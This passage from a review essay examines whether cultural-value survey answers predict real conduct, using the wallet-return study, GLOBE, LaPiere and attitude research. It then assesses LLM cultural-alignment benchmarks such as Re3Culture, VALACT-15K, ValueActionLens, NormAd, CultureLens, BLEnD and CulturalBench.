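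Wallet reporting also explained differences between countries that survey answers did not. Trust alone explained 43 percent of the variation in countries' GDP per person (on a logarithmic scale), and trust and wallet reporting together explained 63 percent. For productivity, the figure rose from 18 to 41 percent. Trust explained 8 percent of the variation in another observed behaviour, how often a country's postal service returned wrongly addressed international letters, and adding wallet reporting raised this to 26 percent. Across 32 such comparisons, wallet reporting contributed most of the explained variation in 29. The survey question about children was a partial exception, since it predicted productivity better than wallet reporting did.

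None of this shows that values cause people to return wallets. Wealth or good government could make people both more trusting and more honest, and Tannenbaum and colleagues make no causal claim about the economic results. The experiment also covered only one kind of act, by front-desk workers in larger cities. But restricting the World Values Survey data to employed people in such cities didn't change the pattern, so the sample probably doesn't explain it.

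### Managers who wanted what their societies lacked

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from GLOBE, a study of leadership and culture that surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. Managers answered many of the questions in two versions, one about how things are and one about how things should be. For example, one question of the first kind was whether people in power try to increase or decrease their social distance from the less powerful. The researchers called answers about how things are "practices" and answers about how things should be "values".

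They expected the two to go together, as did Hofstede, whose well-known diagram of culture is an onion with values at the core and practices in the outer layers. But the correlations across societies were mostly negative, as Maseland and van Hoorn (2009), in *Explaining the Negative Correlation between Values and Practices*, report:

| Dimension | Correlation between "is" and "should be" |
|---|---|
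| Uncertainty avoidance (reliance on rules and order) | −0.62 |
| Institutional collectivism (rewarding collective action) | −0.61 |
| Power distance | −0.43 |
| Future orientation | −0.41 |
| Humane orientation (kindness and generosity) | −0.32 |
| Performance orientation | −0.28 |
| Assertiveness | −0.26 |
| In-group collectivism (loyalty to family and organisation) | Positive, not significant |
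| Gender egalitarianism | 0.32 |

Maseland and van Hoorn explain this with diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more people have of something, the less they care about getting a bit more. If a government took bread away and destroyed it, people would say the government should increase the supply. If it then provided far more bread than they could eat, they would say it should reduce the supply, even though they liked bread as much as before.

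The effect can reverse a comparison between two countries. Suppose that the value of one more unit of something is

marginal value = w / x

where w is how important it is to people in general and x is how much of it they already have. In country A, order has an importance of 8 and people have 8 units of it, so one more unit is worth 1. In country B, order has an importance of 4 and people have only 2 units, so one more is worth 2. A survey would find more order in A and a stronger demand for it in B. A researcher who took the demand as a measure of values would conclude that people in B care about order twice as much as people in A, when they care half as much. Values and practices actually go together in this example, but the survey answers have a negative relationship.

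Maseland and van Hoorn call w a relative weight and the quantity on the left a marginal preference. Hofstede defined values as broad tendencies to prefer some states of affairs to others, which describes the weights. Maseland and van Hoorn argue that value surveys capture both in unknown proportions, so nobody can be sure which one an answer reflects. Inglehart had used the same principle to explain why people in industrial societies came to care less about material goals, but he did not draw this conclusion about the surveys.

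If they are right, some of the questions behind survey-based benchmarks are more affected by this problem than others. One of the ten questions on the Inglehart–Welzel map asks whether *greater* respect for authority would be a good thing, and the answer must depend partly on how much respect people think there is now. Another asks about priorities for the nation, and people tend to prioritize what they lack. The question of whether bribery is ever justifiable is less affected, because it doesn't ask whether people want more or less of something.

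Maseland and van Hoorn suggest a question whose answers would depend less on current conditions. Respondents would imagine that their society no longer existed and choose one of four others to live in, ranging from very free and very unequal to not at all free and very equal. Maseland and van Hoorn expect that people's present situation would still influence their answers somewhat.

### Other explanations for the GLOBE results

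Brewer and Venaik agreed that questionnaires may fail to capture values, but rejected diminishing marginal utility as the explanation for the negative correlations between practices and values in the GLOBE data. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2010), in *Negative practice–value correlations in the GLOBE data*, summarise their objections. Economists developed the law of diminishing marginal utility for material goods, so it may not apply to values, and very few of GLOBE's questions contain "more", "less" or any other word that implies a change.

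Taras and colleagues find neither objection convincing. Many psychological theories of motivation include diminishing returns, and everyone knows the feeling of having had enough of something. The missing words are also easy to infer. Someone who says that people should be encouraged to be tough probably means that they should be tougher than they are.

But they don't think that marginal preferences are necessarily the main explanation either, and they list several others that could produce the same pattern:

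- Practices can change faster than values. If a government reorganises a country's economy from above, people's ideals may still fit the old arrangements.
- Every way of organising a society has costs, and the people who live with them notice them most. A society with strong rules may leave its members wishing for fewer.
- A discontented minority may describe their society in extreme terms and demand the opposite extreme, which pulls the national average in both directions.
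- The questions about how things are came first, so managers may have treated the later ones as requests for improvements.

A correlation between values and practices can mislead when countries differ very little. For example, ten countries might all value and practise something, with five scoring 9 out of 10 on practice and 8 on value, and the other five scoring 8 on practice and 9 on value. The correlation would be −1, even though the two scores are close in every country. This may matter for GLOBE, because every society in its sample scored high on humane orientation.

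The largest limitation is that GLOBE's "practices" are managers' descriptions of their own societies, not observed behavior, and such descriptions can be wrong. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite research in which perceptions of corruption corresponded poorly with observable corruption, both within communities and across countries.

Hofstede argued that GLOBE's respondents could not describe their society independently of their values. Suppose power is distributed the same way in two countries, but managers in one want much more equality. If their disappointment leads them to describe their society as especially unequal, the survey will show a strong desire for equality alongside little equality in practice. Maseland and van Hoorn reply that exaggerating the contrast would create a gap between values and practices, but not a systematic negative correlation. This reply seems inadequate, because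 people with stronger ideals would exaggerate more, which would produce a negative correlation.

For these reasons, the wallet study is better evidence about conduct than GLOBE is. But GLOBE does show that a country's stated ideals can be a poor guide to how its own managers see it. A model that presented what people in a country say should happen as what does happen there would often be wrong, by those managers' account. The negative correlations don't mean that individuals act against their values. Taras and colleagues write that studies of individuals consistently find a positive relationship, and they expect GLOBE's data to show one too if researchers analyse the answers person by person.

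### LaPiere's hotels and the research that followed

Sociologists and psychologists had been arguing about how words relate to actions for decades before GLOBE, and LaPiere's 1934 study started much of the argument. He travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese prejudice, and only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other businesses they visited turned them away. About six months later he wrote to ask each business whether it would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, about nine in ten said no.

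LaPiere's study has serious flaws as a test of whether people do what they say. The best-known, mentioned in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021), is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. Nearly half of the businesses did not reply. The letter was also about Chinese guests in general, while the staff met two particular people travelling with a white professor. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) adds that readers have often misunderstood LaPiere's aim. He thought of an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was challenging the assumption that a questionnaire can measure it.

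A 2012 study found a similar pattern among bed-and-breakfast owners. When a man emailed to book a honeymoon, owners refused or ignored him more often if his partner was also a man. When callers telephoned a different set of owners, every owner accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. Refusing an email request is also an act, so the study compares two kinds of behaviour. It suggests that people discriminate more readily when they don't have to deal with the person directly, which could also explain the replies to LaPiere's letters.

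Later studies measured the attitudes and behaviour of the same people, but still often found only a weak relationship between the two. In 1937, Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no relationship to how much they cheated. By the late 1960s, at least 45 studies had compared attitudes with observed behaviour. Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969 and found that the correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. Critics replied that his review concentrated on experiments and neglected survey research, where the evidence for consistency was stronger.

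Ajzen and colleagues attribute many of these failures to a mismatch between general attitudes and specific acts. To predict a specific act, researchers have to ask about that act. Someone's opinion of trade unions may not predict whether they go to next Tuesday's meeting, because they might be ill or busy. It should better predict how active they are in the union over several years, when such accidents average out.

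This helps explain why the wallet study found correlations of 0.6 when Wicker rarely found 0.3. The researchers typically used about 400 wallets per country, so chance differences between clerks largely averaged out. Averaging survey answers removes much of the variation between respondents in the same way. But a correlation between countries gives little idea of whether a particular clerk who trusts people will return a wallet.

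### The dispute over the attitudinal fallacy

Jerolmack and Khan (2014) revived the argument in sociology with *Talk Is Cheap*. They defined the attitudinal fallacy as inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it, and accused many researchers who use interviews and surveys of routinely committing it.

Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said about hiring with what they did. When the researchers described a black applicant with a criminal record, 61.7 percent of employers said they would be likely to hire him. When such applicants actually applied, 14.7 percent of employers called back. LaPiere found a gap in the opposite direction, with hotels treating people better than they had said they would. So there is no simple correction, such as assuming that people always make themselves sound more tolerant than they are.

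Jerolmack and Khan argue that both opinions and actions depend on the situation, and that an interview is only one situation among many. So they don't think people whose answers differ from their behaviour are necessarily lying, or that better questions would reveal their real attitudes. Factory workers in a 1958 study exaggerated how often they went to union meetings, apparently because they reported how often they pictured themselves going. In a small Kansas town, residents agreed in public that drinking was wrong, but many drank moderately at home. The sociologist who studied them considered both the public view and the private behaviour genuine. The town voted to stay dry, so the public view predicted how residents voted but not whether they drank at home.

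Jerolmack and Khan conclude that researchers who rely on what people say should either limit their claims to what people say or show that it predicts the behaviour in question. They recommend ethnography, in which a researcher spends time among people and observes them, as one of the best ways to show this, but acknowledge that its findings may not generalise beyond the people observed.

One of Jerolmack and Khan's targets was the sociologist Stephen Vaisey, who had argued in 2009 that multiple-choice surveys are better than interviews for studying how culture affects action. He reasoned that people struggle to explain their moral decisions but can recognise an answer that feels right, much as a witness may pick a suspect out of a line-up without being able to describe him. In a large American study of teenagers, how respondents said in 2002 that they would decide between right and wrong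 strongly predicted the behaviour they reported in 2005. Jerolmack and Khan objected that Vaisey had compared one set of survey answers with another. Teenagers who wanted to look principled in 2002 may still have wanted to in 2005, which could help explain the result.

Vaisey replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy: Why We Need Many Methods to Study Culture* (2014). Cerulo also argued for a more moderate version of the critique in *Reassessing the Problem* (2014).

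The wallet data are a better response to Jerolmack and Khan than the data on teenagers. The clerks were not asked to report their own behaviour, and other people answered the surveys, so a wish to look good could not have created the link between answers and behaviour. The wallet data therefore provide the evidence Jerolmack and Khan asked for that answers predict behaviour, at least for a few questions and for comparisons between countries. They don't justify the general assumption that Jerolmack and Khan were criticising.

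### When answers go with conduct

Voting is one of the behaviors that surveys predict best. Jerolmack and Khan themselves note correlations as high as 0.85 between what people say about voting and what they do. The question and the act are about the same thing, most people can vote as they like, and a secret ballot protects them from anyone who disapproves. Each of these conditions seems to help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

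The evidence that stated values go with behavior is strongest for specific questions, as older research on attitudes shows. But even when Pager and Quillian described an applicant in some detail, employers' answers were a very misleading guide to what they would do.

Reputation may explain part of that difference. An employer risks nothing by agreeing to hire an imaginary applicant, and sounds fair-minded, while hiring a real one seems risky. The incentives were reversed at LaPiere's hotels, where refusing guests by letter was easy and refusing them at the desk was awkward. People may have chosen the easier response each time. If so, answers should predict conduct best when the same response is easy both to give and to act on. Risk to reputation is only one of the things that can make a response hard.

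But removing the pressure to give an acceptable answer may help less than expected. Psychologists once hoped that disguised questions and physical measures, such as palm sweat, would reveal people's true attitudes and so predict behaviour better. According to Ajzen and colleagues, few researchers tested this, and those who did found that direct questions predicted behaviour better than disguised ones. Many physical measures seemed to register arousal instead of attitudes.

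The Nigerian drivers did not meet the condition of being free to act. Ajzen and colleagues count people's sense of control among the main influences on behaviour, along with their attitude to the act and what they think others expect of them. A clerk with a lost wallet needs only to send an email, while a driver at a checkpoint has much less choice, whatever he thinks of bribery.

These conditions could help researchers choose benchmark questions, but they would still need to check each question against behavior, since even the two trust questions gave such different results. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked five questions from the World Values Survey. GlobalOpinionQA alone uses 353 from that survey, and its alignment score weights every question equally, whether or not the answers relate to how people behave.

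## Whether general values settle particular situations

Two sisters might both tell an interviewer that caring for one's parents is very important, and that living one's own life is too. Then their father has a stroke. One sister moves back home, and the other keeps her job in the city and pays for a nurse. Both answered honestly and each acted on a value she had endorsed, but no one could have predicted from their identical answers which sister would move. A survey match supports a claim about how people live only if general values settle cases like this one (the fifth premise), and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

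Value surveys usually ask about one value at a time, so respondents can rate many of them highly without choosing between them. Even a single value may not settle what to do. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, give the example of someone who asks whether to get some sleep before an exam or help a friend study. An adviser who believes in putting oneself in another's shoes might recommend sleep after imagining the asker's position, or helping after imagining the friend's.

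People can also reach the same answer from different values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant from Singapore and one from China who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the second worried about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about an accurate report that caused a panic.

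Most research on this question uses Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature).

### The same people, asked in general and in particular

Yao and colleagues' dataset, Re3Culture, allows a direct test, because the same people answered general questionnaires and questions about situations. It covers China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Local agencies recruited people with long-standing ties to each country and sought a range of ages, regions and ethnic groups, but did not try to match the population exactly. A 21-item Schwartz questionnaire and one of Hofstede's were completed by 924 people. They gave 6,402 answers to 4,219 situated questions. Those who answered any gave 12.7 answers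 on average, which implies that only about 500 people answered them.

The questions came from logs of chatbot conversations and from earlier datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that facts alone could settle or that seemed contrived. The researchers then kept only those on which language models, playing people from different cultures, ranked values differently. Participants chose from the remaining questions and answered one only if they scored it at least 4 on each of importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They picked the relevant values from a list of up to 12, adding their own if necessary, ranked them and wrote an answer.

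Participants did all this twice, once for their own view and once for what they believed their community expects. One question was whether a person should stay in the background. A participant from Singapore put modesty first for the community's view but rewarding competence first for their own. The answer about the community is close to a perceived injunctive norm.

The two sets of reports were similar overall, but language models that played members of a community generally came closer to its perceived expectations than to its members' personal views. A developer who used such models in place of participants might therefore learn a country's public image better than its people's opinions. Groups within a country also differed from each other nearly as much as countries did, with average distances of 0.306 and 0.354 respectively on the Schwartz questionnaire.

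### A questionnaire slightly better than a coin

To compare the questionnaire with the situated answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign each value label that participants had chosen to one of Schwartz's ten types. They gave the label a participant ranked first a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1. For every pair of chosen types with different weights, they checked whether the participant's questionnaire scores put the two in the same order, skipping pairs with tied scores.

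Suppose one of the sisters ranks caring for dependents above both long-term financial security and making her own life choices. These would probably count as benevolence, security and self-direction. If her questionnaire scores for the three are 4.5, 4.0 and 5.0, benevolence is correctly above security but wrongly below self-direction, so the questionnaire's accuracy is 0.5.

Across the dataset, accuracy was about 0.53, while guessing would give 0.50. Participants' own questionnaires did better than those of people with quite different values, so they do carry some information, but very little. If the two sets of priorities followed a joint bell curve, accuracy would be related to their correlation r by

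accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

and an accuracy of 0.53 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.09.

The order of values also changed with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received 20.1 percent of the total weight on average and self-direction 15.3 percent. On questions about personal life choices, conformity received 11.5 percent and self-direction 36.1 percent. A national profile that always ranked one of these values above the other would be wrong about one of the topics.

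The materials may explain part of this reversal. Each question had its own list of values, and a question about the law probably had more labels about obeying rules. Participants also chose their own topics, so these averages don't show that the same person put conformity first in one case and self-direction first in another.

Several features of the test could make the link between general and situated values look weaker than it is:

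- Some labels fit more than one type. One of the most common was "balancing personal autonomy with group harmony", which GPT-5.4 had to file under a single type. Errors of this kind push accuracy towards 0.50, as does a questionnaire with only about two items for each value.
- The lists of values came mostly from language models playing people of different cultures. Participants could add their own values, but a ready-made list may have steered them towards the same choices.
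- The test covers only the order of the values a participant chose. Someone who cares about tradition may choose traditional values more often than other people do, and the test gives the questionnaire no credit for predicting that.
- Participants may not have held their rankings firmly. A language model judged that 95.3 percent of the written answers fitted the participant's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5 percent still fitted. In most cases, then, the answer was compatible with either order, and no questionnaire could reliably predict an arbitrary one.

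A different kind of limitation is that the researchers and participants deliberately chose situations in which reasonable people would rank values differently. General values may be a better guide when only one value is at stake, as in deciding whether to return a neighbour's lost keys. But people tend to ask for advice when they face a dilemma, so contested questions are a fair test of whether survey answers can guide a chatbot's advice. The result is discouraging for that use, even if the true accuracy is several points higher than 0.53.

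### Averages over many situations

As with attitudes and behaviour, a questionnaire might predict a person's choices overall better than each choice separately. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers choices overall. Its benchmark, VALACT-15K, starts from 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers divided these twenty actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions in total. Two experts asked to identify the option expressing a given value were right 91.3 percent of the time on average.

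Participants completed a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire and then answered more than 100 of the scenario questions. The scenario score for each value was the share of choices that went to options expressing it. Questionnaire and scenario scores correlated at 0.41 for 47 Americans and at an average of 0.32 for ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

The human figure compares the group's average questionnaire profile with its average scenario profile, so it is calculated from ten points, one for each value. If those ten values were a random sample from a longer list, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about −0.30 to 0.83. More participants would make each point more precise but would not add points.

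Huang and colleagues calculated that 43 people were enough to estimate average choices with the precision they wanted, so their sample of 47 is adequate for that. It can't show that people are more consistent than models, since 0.41 and 0.32 are so close. It also can't show whether the link differs between cultures, because all 47 people were born and lived in the United States. And a correlation between group averages doesn't show whether the people who care most about security choose the secure option more often than others do.

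Careless answering probably doesn't explain the weak correlation. When participants saw a question twice with its options reordered, they gave the same answer 69.4 percent of the time. That much inconsistency would add noise to one person's profile, but it should largely average out across 47 people.

A more likely explanation is that some options were more sensible than others. If someone asks how to pay off a debt, the option that expresses hedonism is usually bad advice, and people will avoid it however much they value pleasure. This would also explain why the average scenario profiles of people and models correlated at 0.99, even though individual participants differed greatly. The scenario scores would then depend partly on which values match good solutions to the problems people post on Reddit.

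The models' scenario profiles were also nearly identical to each other, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between every pair, whether the developers were American or Chinese. Their questionnaire profiles differed somewhat more, so two models could get different scores on a survey-based benchmark and still favour the same values when choosing what to do.

The models' low correlation is unlikely to come from misunderstanding the values. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the option that expressed a particular value, the models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who held the value; the largest drop was 6.6 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

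Taubenfeld and colleagues matched the general statements to the situations more closely. They turned questionnaire items on four personality traits, such as impulsiveness and empathy, into 2,262 requests for advice, each with one action that fits the item and one that goes against it. The models had to choose one action but answered in their own words, and another model recorded their choice. Across 25 models, self-reports still predicted advice poorly. For example, models often agreed that one should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option.

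Ten people chose an action for each request, and where they split evenly, a model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time on average. These items concern personality, not culture, but the result also matters for any benchmark that compares distributions of answers, because a model could reproduce a country's divided opinions on a survey and still give the same advice to nearly everyone who asks.

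### Stated values and chosen actions in 12 countries

ValueActionLens, the test in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from a more detailed Schwartz list, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Annotators with relevant cultural backgrounds checked 90 of them and judged 88 percent correct.

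Seven models then stated how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario and, in a second task, chose between the two actions. The researchers averaged the results over eight wordings of each task. The gap is |v − a|, where v is the stated agreement and a is the chosen action, both on the same scale.

They also reduced both results to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score, which here equals

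F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

where B is the number of cases in which the model disagreed with the value in both tasks, and M is the number of mismatches between the tasks. A score of 1 means there were no mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had the highest overall score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the lowest, 0.18.

These scores make the gap look larger than it is, because the formula ignores cases in which a model agreed with a value in both tasks, and models agreed with most values. The two tasks gave different results in only 14 to 19 percent of cases. If two unrelated sets of answers each contained 75 percent agreement, they would differ in 37.5 percent of cases. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches of the seven models, yet its F1 score was lower than GPT-4o-mini's.

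GPT-4o-mini had some of its largest gaps on being independent and choosing one's own goals. Choosing one's own goals had the largest gap of all 56 values in the Philippines but a small one in the United States. Several models also had lower F1 scores for African and Asian countries. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. Gemma 2, however, scored 0.46 for both the United States and Uganda. F1 depends on how often a model disagrees with a value, so some of the differences between countries may reflect different rates of disagreement rather than inconsistency.

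One of Shen and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to say what counts as a gap between values and actions. Asked about work in India, a model rejected "social power" as a value but chose an action in which the speaker makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to deadlines. Many managers with no interest in power do the same. The general value leaves open whether this behaviour expresses social power. The test compares a model's answers only with each other, so it can't show whether either answer fits India.

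In all these studies, respondents only say which action they would choose, as Pager and Quillian's employers did. A sister can say in a questionnaire that she would move home without having to give up her job. For people, any gap between general judgments and judgments about particular situations therefore adds to the gap between judgment and conduct. But when a chatbot advises a user, giving the advice is its conduct, so the free-form answers that Taubenfeld and colleagues collected are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice ones.

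### Training on survey answers

If general values settled particular cases, training a model on a country's survey answers should improve its judgments about situations there. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for ten language communities, such as Arabic speakers in Iraq and Jordan. They trained a separate version of a model on each community's World Values Survey answers, then had each version judge whether texts in that community's language were offensive. The 68,607 texts came from 59 existing datasets, so their labels are only a rough record of each community's standards.

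The effect of training depended on the model. The average F1 score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but the instruction-trained version's score fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The base model's improvement may have little to do with culture, because training also reduced its share of unusable answers from 20.1 to 14.7 percent. The instruction-trained model's score fell even though its share of unusable answers dropped more, from 21.2 to 10.8 percent.

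A more telling test is whether the version trained on Korean answers scores highest on Korean texts. For each community, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided the score of its own version by the highest score that any version achieved on the same texts. The average would be 1 if every community's own version had the highest score. For the instruction-trained Llama, it was 0.76.

The model's score on the first measure rose to 0.89 when the researchers added NormAd, a collection of everyday situations and local norms, to the survey answers. Its score on the offensive texts rose by 11 points. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 gained only 0.02 on the first measure, and their scores on the texts hardly changed. Adding Wikipedia articles on top of NormAd erased the gain in all three models.

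A later experiment found clearer effects on judgments of particular situations. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to give one of Schwartz's values the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, while keeping their other ratings the same. The models then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has refused to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model trained to give security the lowest rating should be more likely to blame the writer.

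The researchers measured how far the probabilities of the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Averaged over values, the gains were 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. This measure counts probability twice when it moves from one verdict to its opposite, so a gain of 10.6 can mean that only 5.3 percentage points moved. The survey ratings had changed much more, with the rating of the value concerned falling by over two points on the six-point scale.

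Conformity was an exception. The models rated it lower after training, but none of the three shifted its judgments in the expected direction. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording was responsible, because most of the training statements about conformity described restraint and following rules. When GPT-4o rewrote them as things a person actively does, the average shift became positive in all three models. When it rewrote the universalism statements as restraint, Qwen3 8B's gain of 14.6 points became a loss of 11.8. The effect of training therefore depended on the statements' phrasing as well as the value they expressed.

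The experiment shows that survey-style training can change judgments about situations, but the training pushed one value to the bottom of the scale and was not meant to match any country. Countries usually differ by much less than this shift. Raising a value to 6 had a much weaker effect, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly.

Re3Culture provides more direct evidence about countries. Yao and colleagues found that telling large general-purpose models to answer as members of a community brought them closer to its answers on Hofstede's questionnaire, but did not consistently bring them closer to the values that people there applied to situations. A developer who picked a prompt because it improved the questionnaire match could not assume that it had also improved the model's advice.

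## Benchmarks built from everyday situations

If general values don't settle particular cases, a benchmark can ask about those cases directly. Suppose a guest at a friend's house finishes everything on his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. According to one benchmark, this is not acceptable in Egypt, because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. Hosts in Cairo and Chicago might agree in a survey that guests should appreciate a cook's effort, but still interpret an empty plate differently.

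A situated test item like this one has a concrete setting, people in a defined relationship, and an act. The model has to judge the act or, in some benchmarks, respond to it. Other tests of everyday culture contain only questions about what people in a country usually eat or do. For both kinds of test, what a high score means depends largely on where the right answers came from.

### Answers from a written guide

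Michael's dinner is one of 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries that make up *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024). It went from source to score like this:

1. The Cultural Atlas, an online guide that Australian organisations produce to teach the Australian public about other cultures, says that leaving a small amount of food is correct in Egypt. Its writers interview community members, and experts and religious leaders check the entries.
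2. GPT-4 Turbo received this norm and wrote a story in which somebody breaks it, without naming a country. It also wrote down the rule and a more general value behind it, "respect and appreciation for the host's effort".
3. GPT-4 checked that the story, the rule and the value fitted together.
4. The model under test reads the story with one of three hints, which are the country, the country plus the value, or the rule. It then says whether Michael's behaviour was acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral.
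5. The key says "no", so only that answer counts as correct. The model's score is its share of correct answers over all the stories.

Random guessing would score about 33 percent. The best models of the time, which included GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, scored 51 to 56 percent when given only the country and 59 to 63 percent when given the country and the value. GPT-4 scored 87.6 percent when given the rule. Students from India, China and South Korea, given the country and the value, averaged 91.6 percent on stories about their own countries, but each country's test had only 12 stories.

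The "neutral" label, which marks stories the rule doesn't apply to, makes the scores harder to interpret. In a Mexican example, Alex offers part of a meal to a friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the rule is about complimenting food. The story is labelled "neutral", but most people would probably call Alex's behaviour acceptable, so a model that answers "yes" hasn't necessarily misjudged Mexican manners. Strong models got only 42 percent of the neutral stories right even when they had the rule. People got 98 percent, so the label can be learned. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) used only the yes and no items and still reported no more than 59 percent for GPT-5.

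A newer benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on the same guide and covers the same number of countries. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (*The Culture Within*, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extract the guide's norms and write a situation, a question and two contrasting actions for each norm. In one Indonesian scenario, a guest hands the host of a birthday party a wrapped present, and the host can open it right away or set it aside. According to the guide, Indonesians don't open gifts immediately.

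The models answered every question twice, once by choosing an action and once by writing advice in their own words. Two other language models judged the advice, and each agreed with human labels about 86 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, then the percentage of written answers that fitted the guide.

| What the model is told | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
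|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 69.9 / 43.7 | 77.8 / 40.4 | 75.9 / 51.9 |
| The country | 75.6 / 58.2 | 83.7 / 63.2 | 87.3 / 74.5 |
| The country and the true norm | 93.4 / 92.6 | 98.1 / 93.1 | 98.3 / 95.5 |
| The country and a false norm | 36.0 / 17.6 | 29.1 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 42.9 |

Models chose correctly 70 to 78 percent of the time even when they were not told which country the question concerned, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Naming the country added only 6 to 11 points. Much of the multiple-choice score therefore reflects norms that hold in many places, or options that sound sensible anywhere. Written advice is a better test of country-specific knowledge, and naming the country added 15 to 23 points on that task.

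Including a false norm in the prompt lowered the share of suitable advice more than leaving the country out did. When Arif and colleagues blocked Llama and Gemma from using the stated norm while they answered, the share returned almost exactly to its level with the country alone, which shows that the models had retained their knowledge of the country. A chatbot that looks up local customs on an unreliable website might therefore repeat the website's mistakes even when it could have answered correctly without it.

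CultureLens also shows how far a general value narrows down what to do. For 3,495 scenarios, the researchers wrote a value statement, such as "Avoiding harm or offense to others is important". Models given only the country gave suitable advice 63 to 77 percent of the time. Adding the value statement raised this to 76 to 89 percent, and adding the norm as well raised it to 92 to 98 percent. Without the norm, the models often did not arrive at the specific act the guide describes, even when they had the value statement.

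### Answers from residents

Other benchmarks use answers from people who live in a place. For *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, including one about a common snack for preschool children. The researchers put the name of each country or region into every template and had at least five residents answer each question, replacing anyone who didn't know the answer. Each resident could give up to three answers.

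In the short-answer version, a model's reply is correct if any of these residents gave the same answer. In the multiple-choice version, only the most popular local answer is correct, and the wrong options come from other countries. If three residents named fruit and one named yoghurt, either answer would be correct in the short-answer version, but only "fruit" would be correct in the multiple-choice version. There are 15,000 short-answer questions and 37,557 multiple-choice ones.

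The 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79 percent on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12 percent on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language than in English when that language was widely written, but did better in English when the local language had little text online.

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 33 language-culture pairs and ran it as a competition. They ranked teams on the new questions because some models might have been trained on the 2024 release. The best team averaged 59.5 percent on short answers, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction. GPT-4.1 scored 85.2 percent for Singapore in English, 43.4 percent for Morocco in English and 31.2 percent for Morocco in Arabic.

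Some of those Moroccan errors may be differences in wording. The organisers require an exact match after standardising word endings and accents, because answers with similar meanings can still be wrong. For example, having a croissant for breakfast is different from having cake or bread.

For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead asked contributors for customs that a language model might get wrong. One was that Singaporeans reserve seats with packets of tissues. An AI helper turned each custom into a question with four options, and contributors revised the question to make it harder. Five people from the region then answered it, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the same option. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

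Scores depended heavily on the question format. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models, scored 89.6 percent when it chose one of four options, close to the human score of 92.4 percent. Its score fell to 61.4 percent when it had to mark each option true or false and get all four right, while the human score stayed the same. Chiu and colleagues found one shortcut that helps with the easier format. A program that was not given the question scored 40 percent by picking the option most closely associated with the country's name, as chopsticks are with China.

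Neither benchmark gives much detail about the situation. The seat question omits whether the diner is alone, whether someone else wants the table, and how busy the place is. Residents report a descriptive norm as they perceive it.

### Role-play of a single practice

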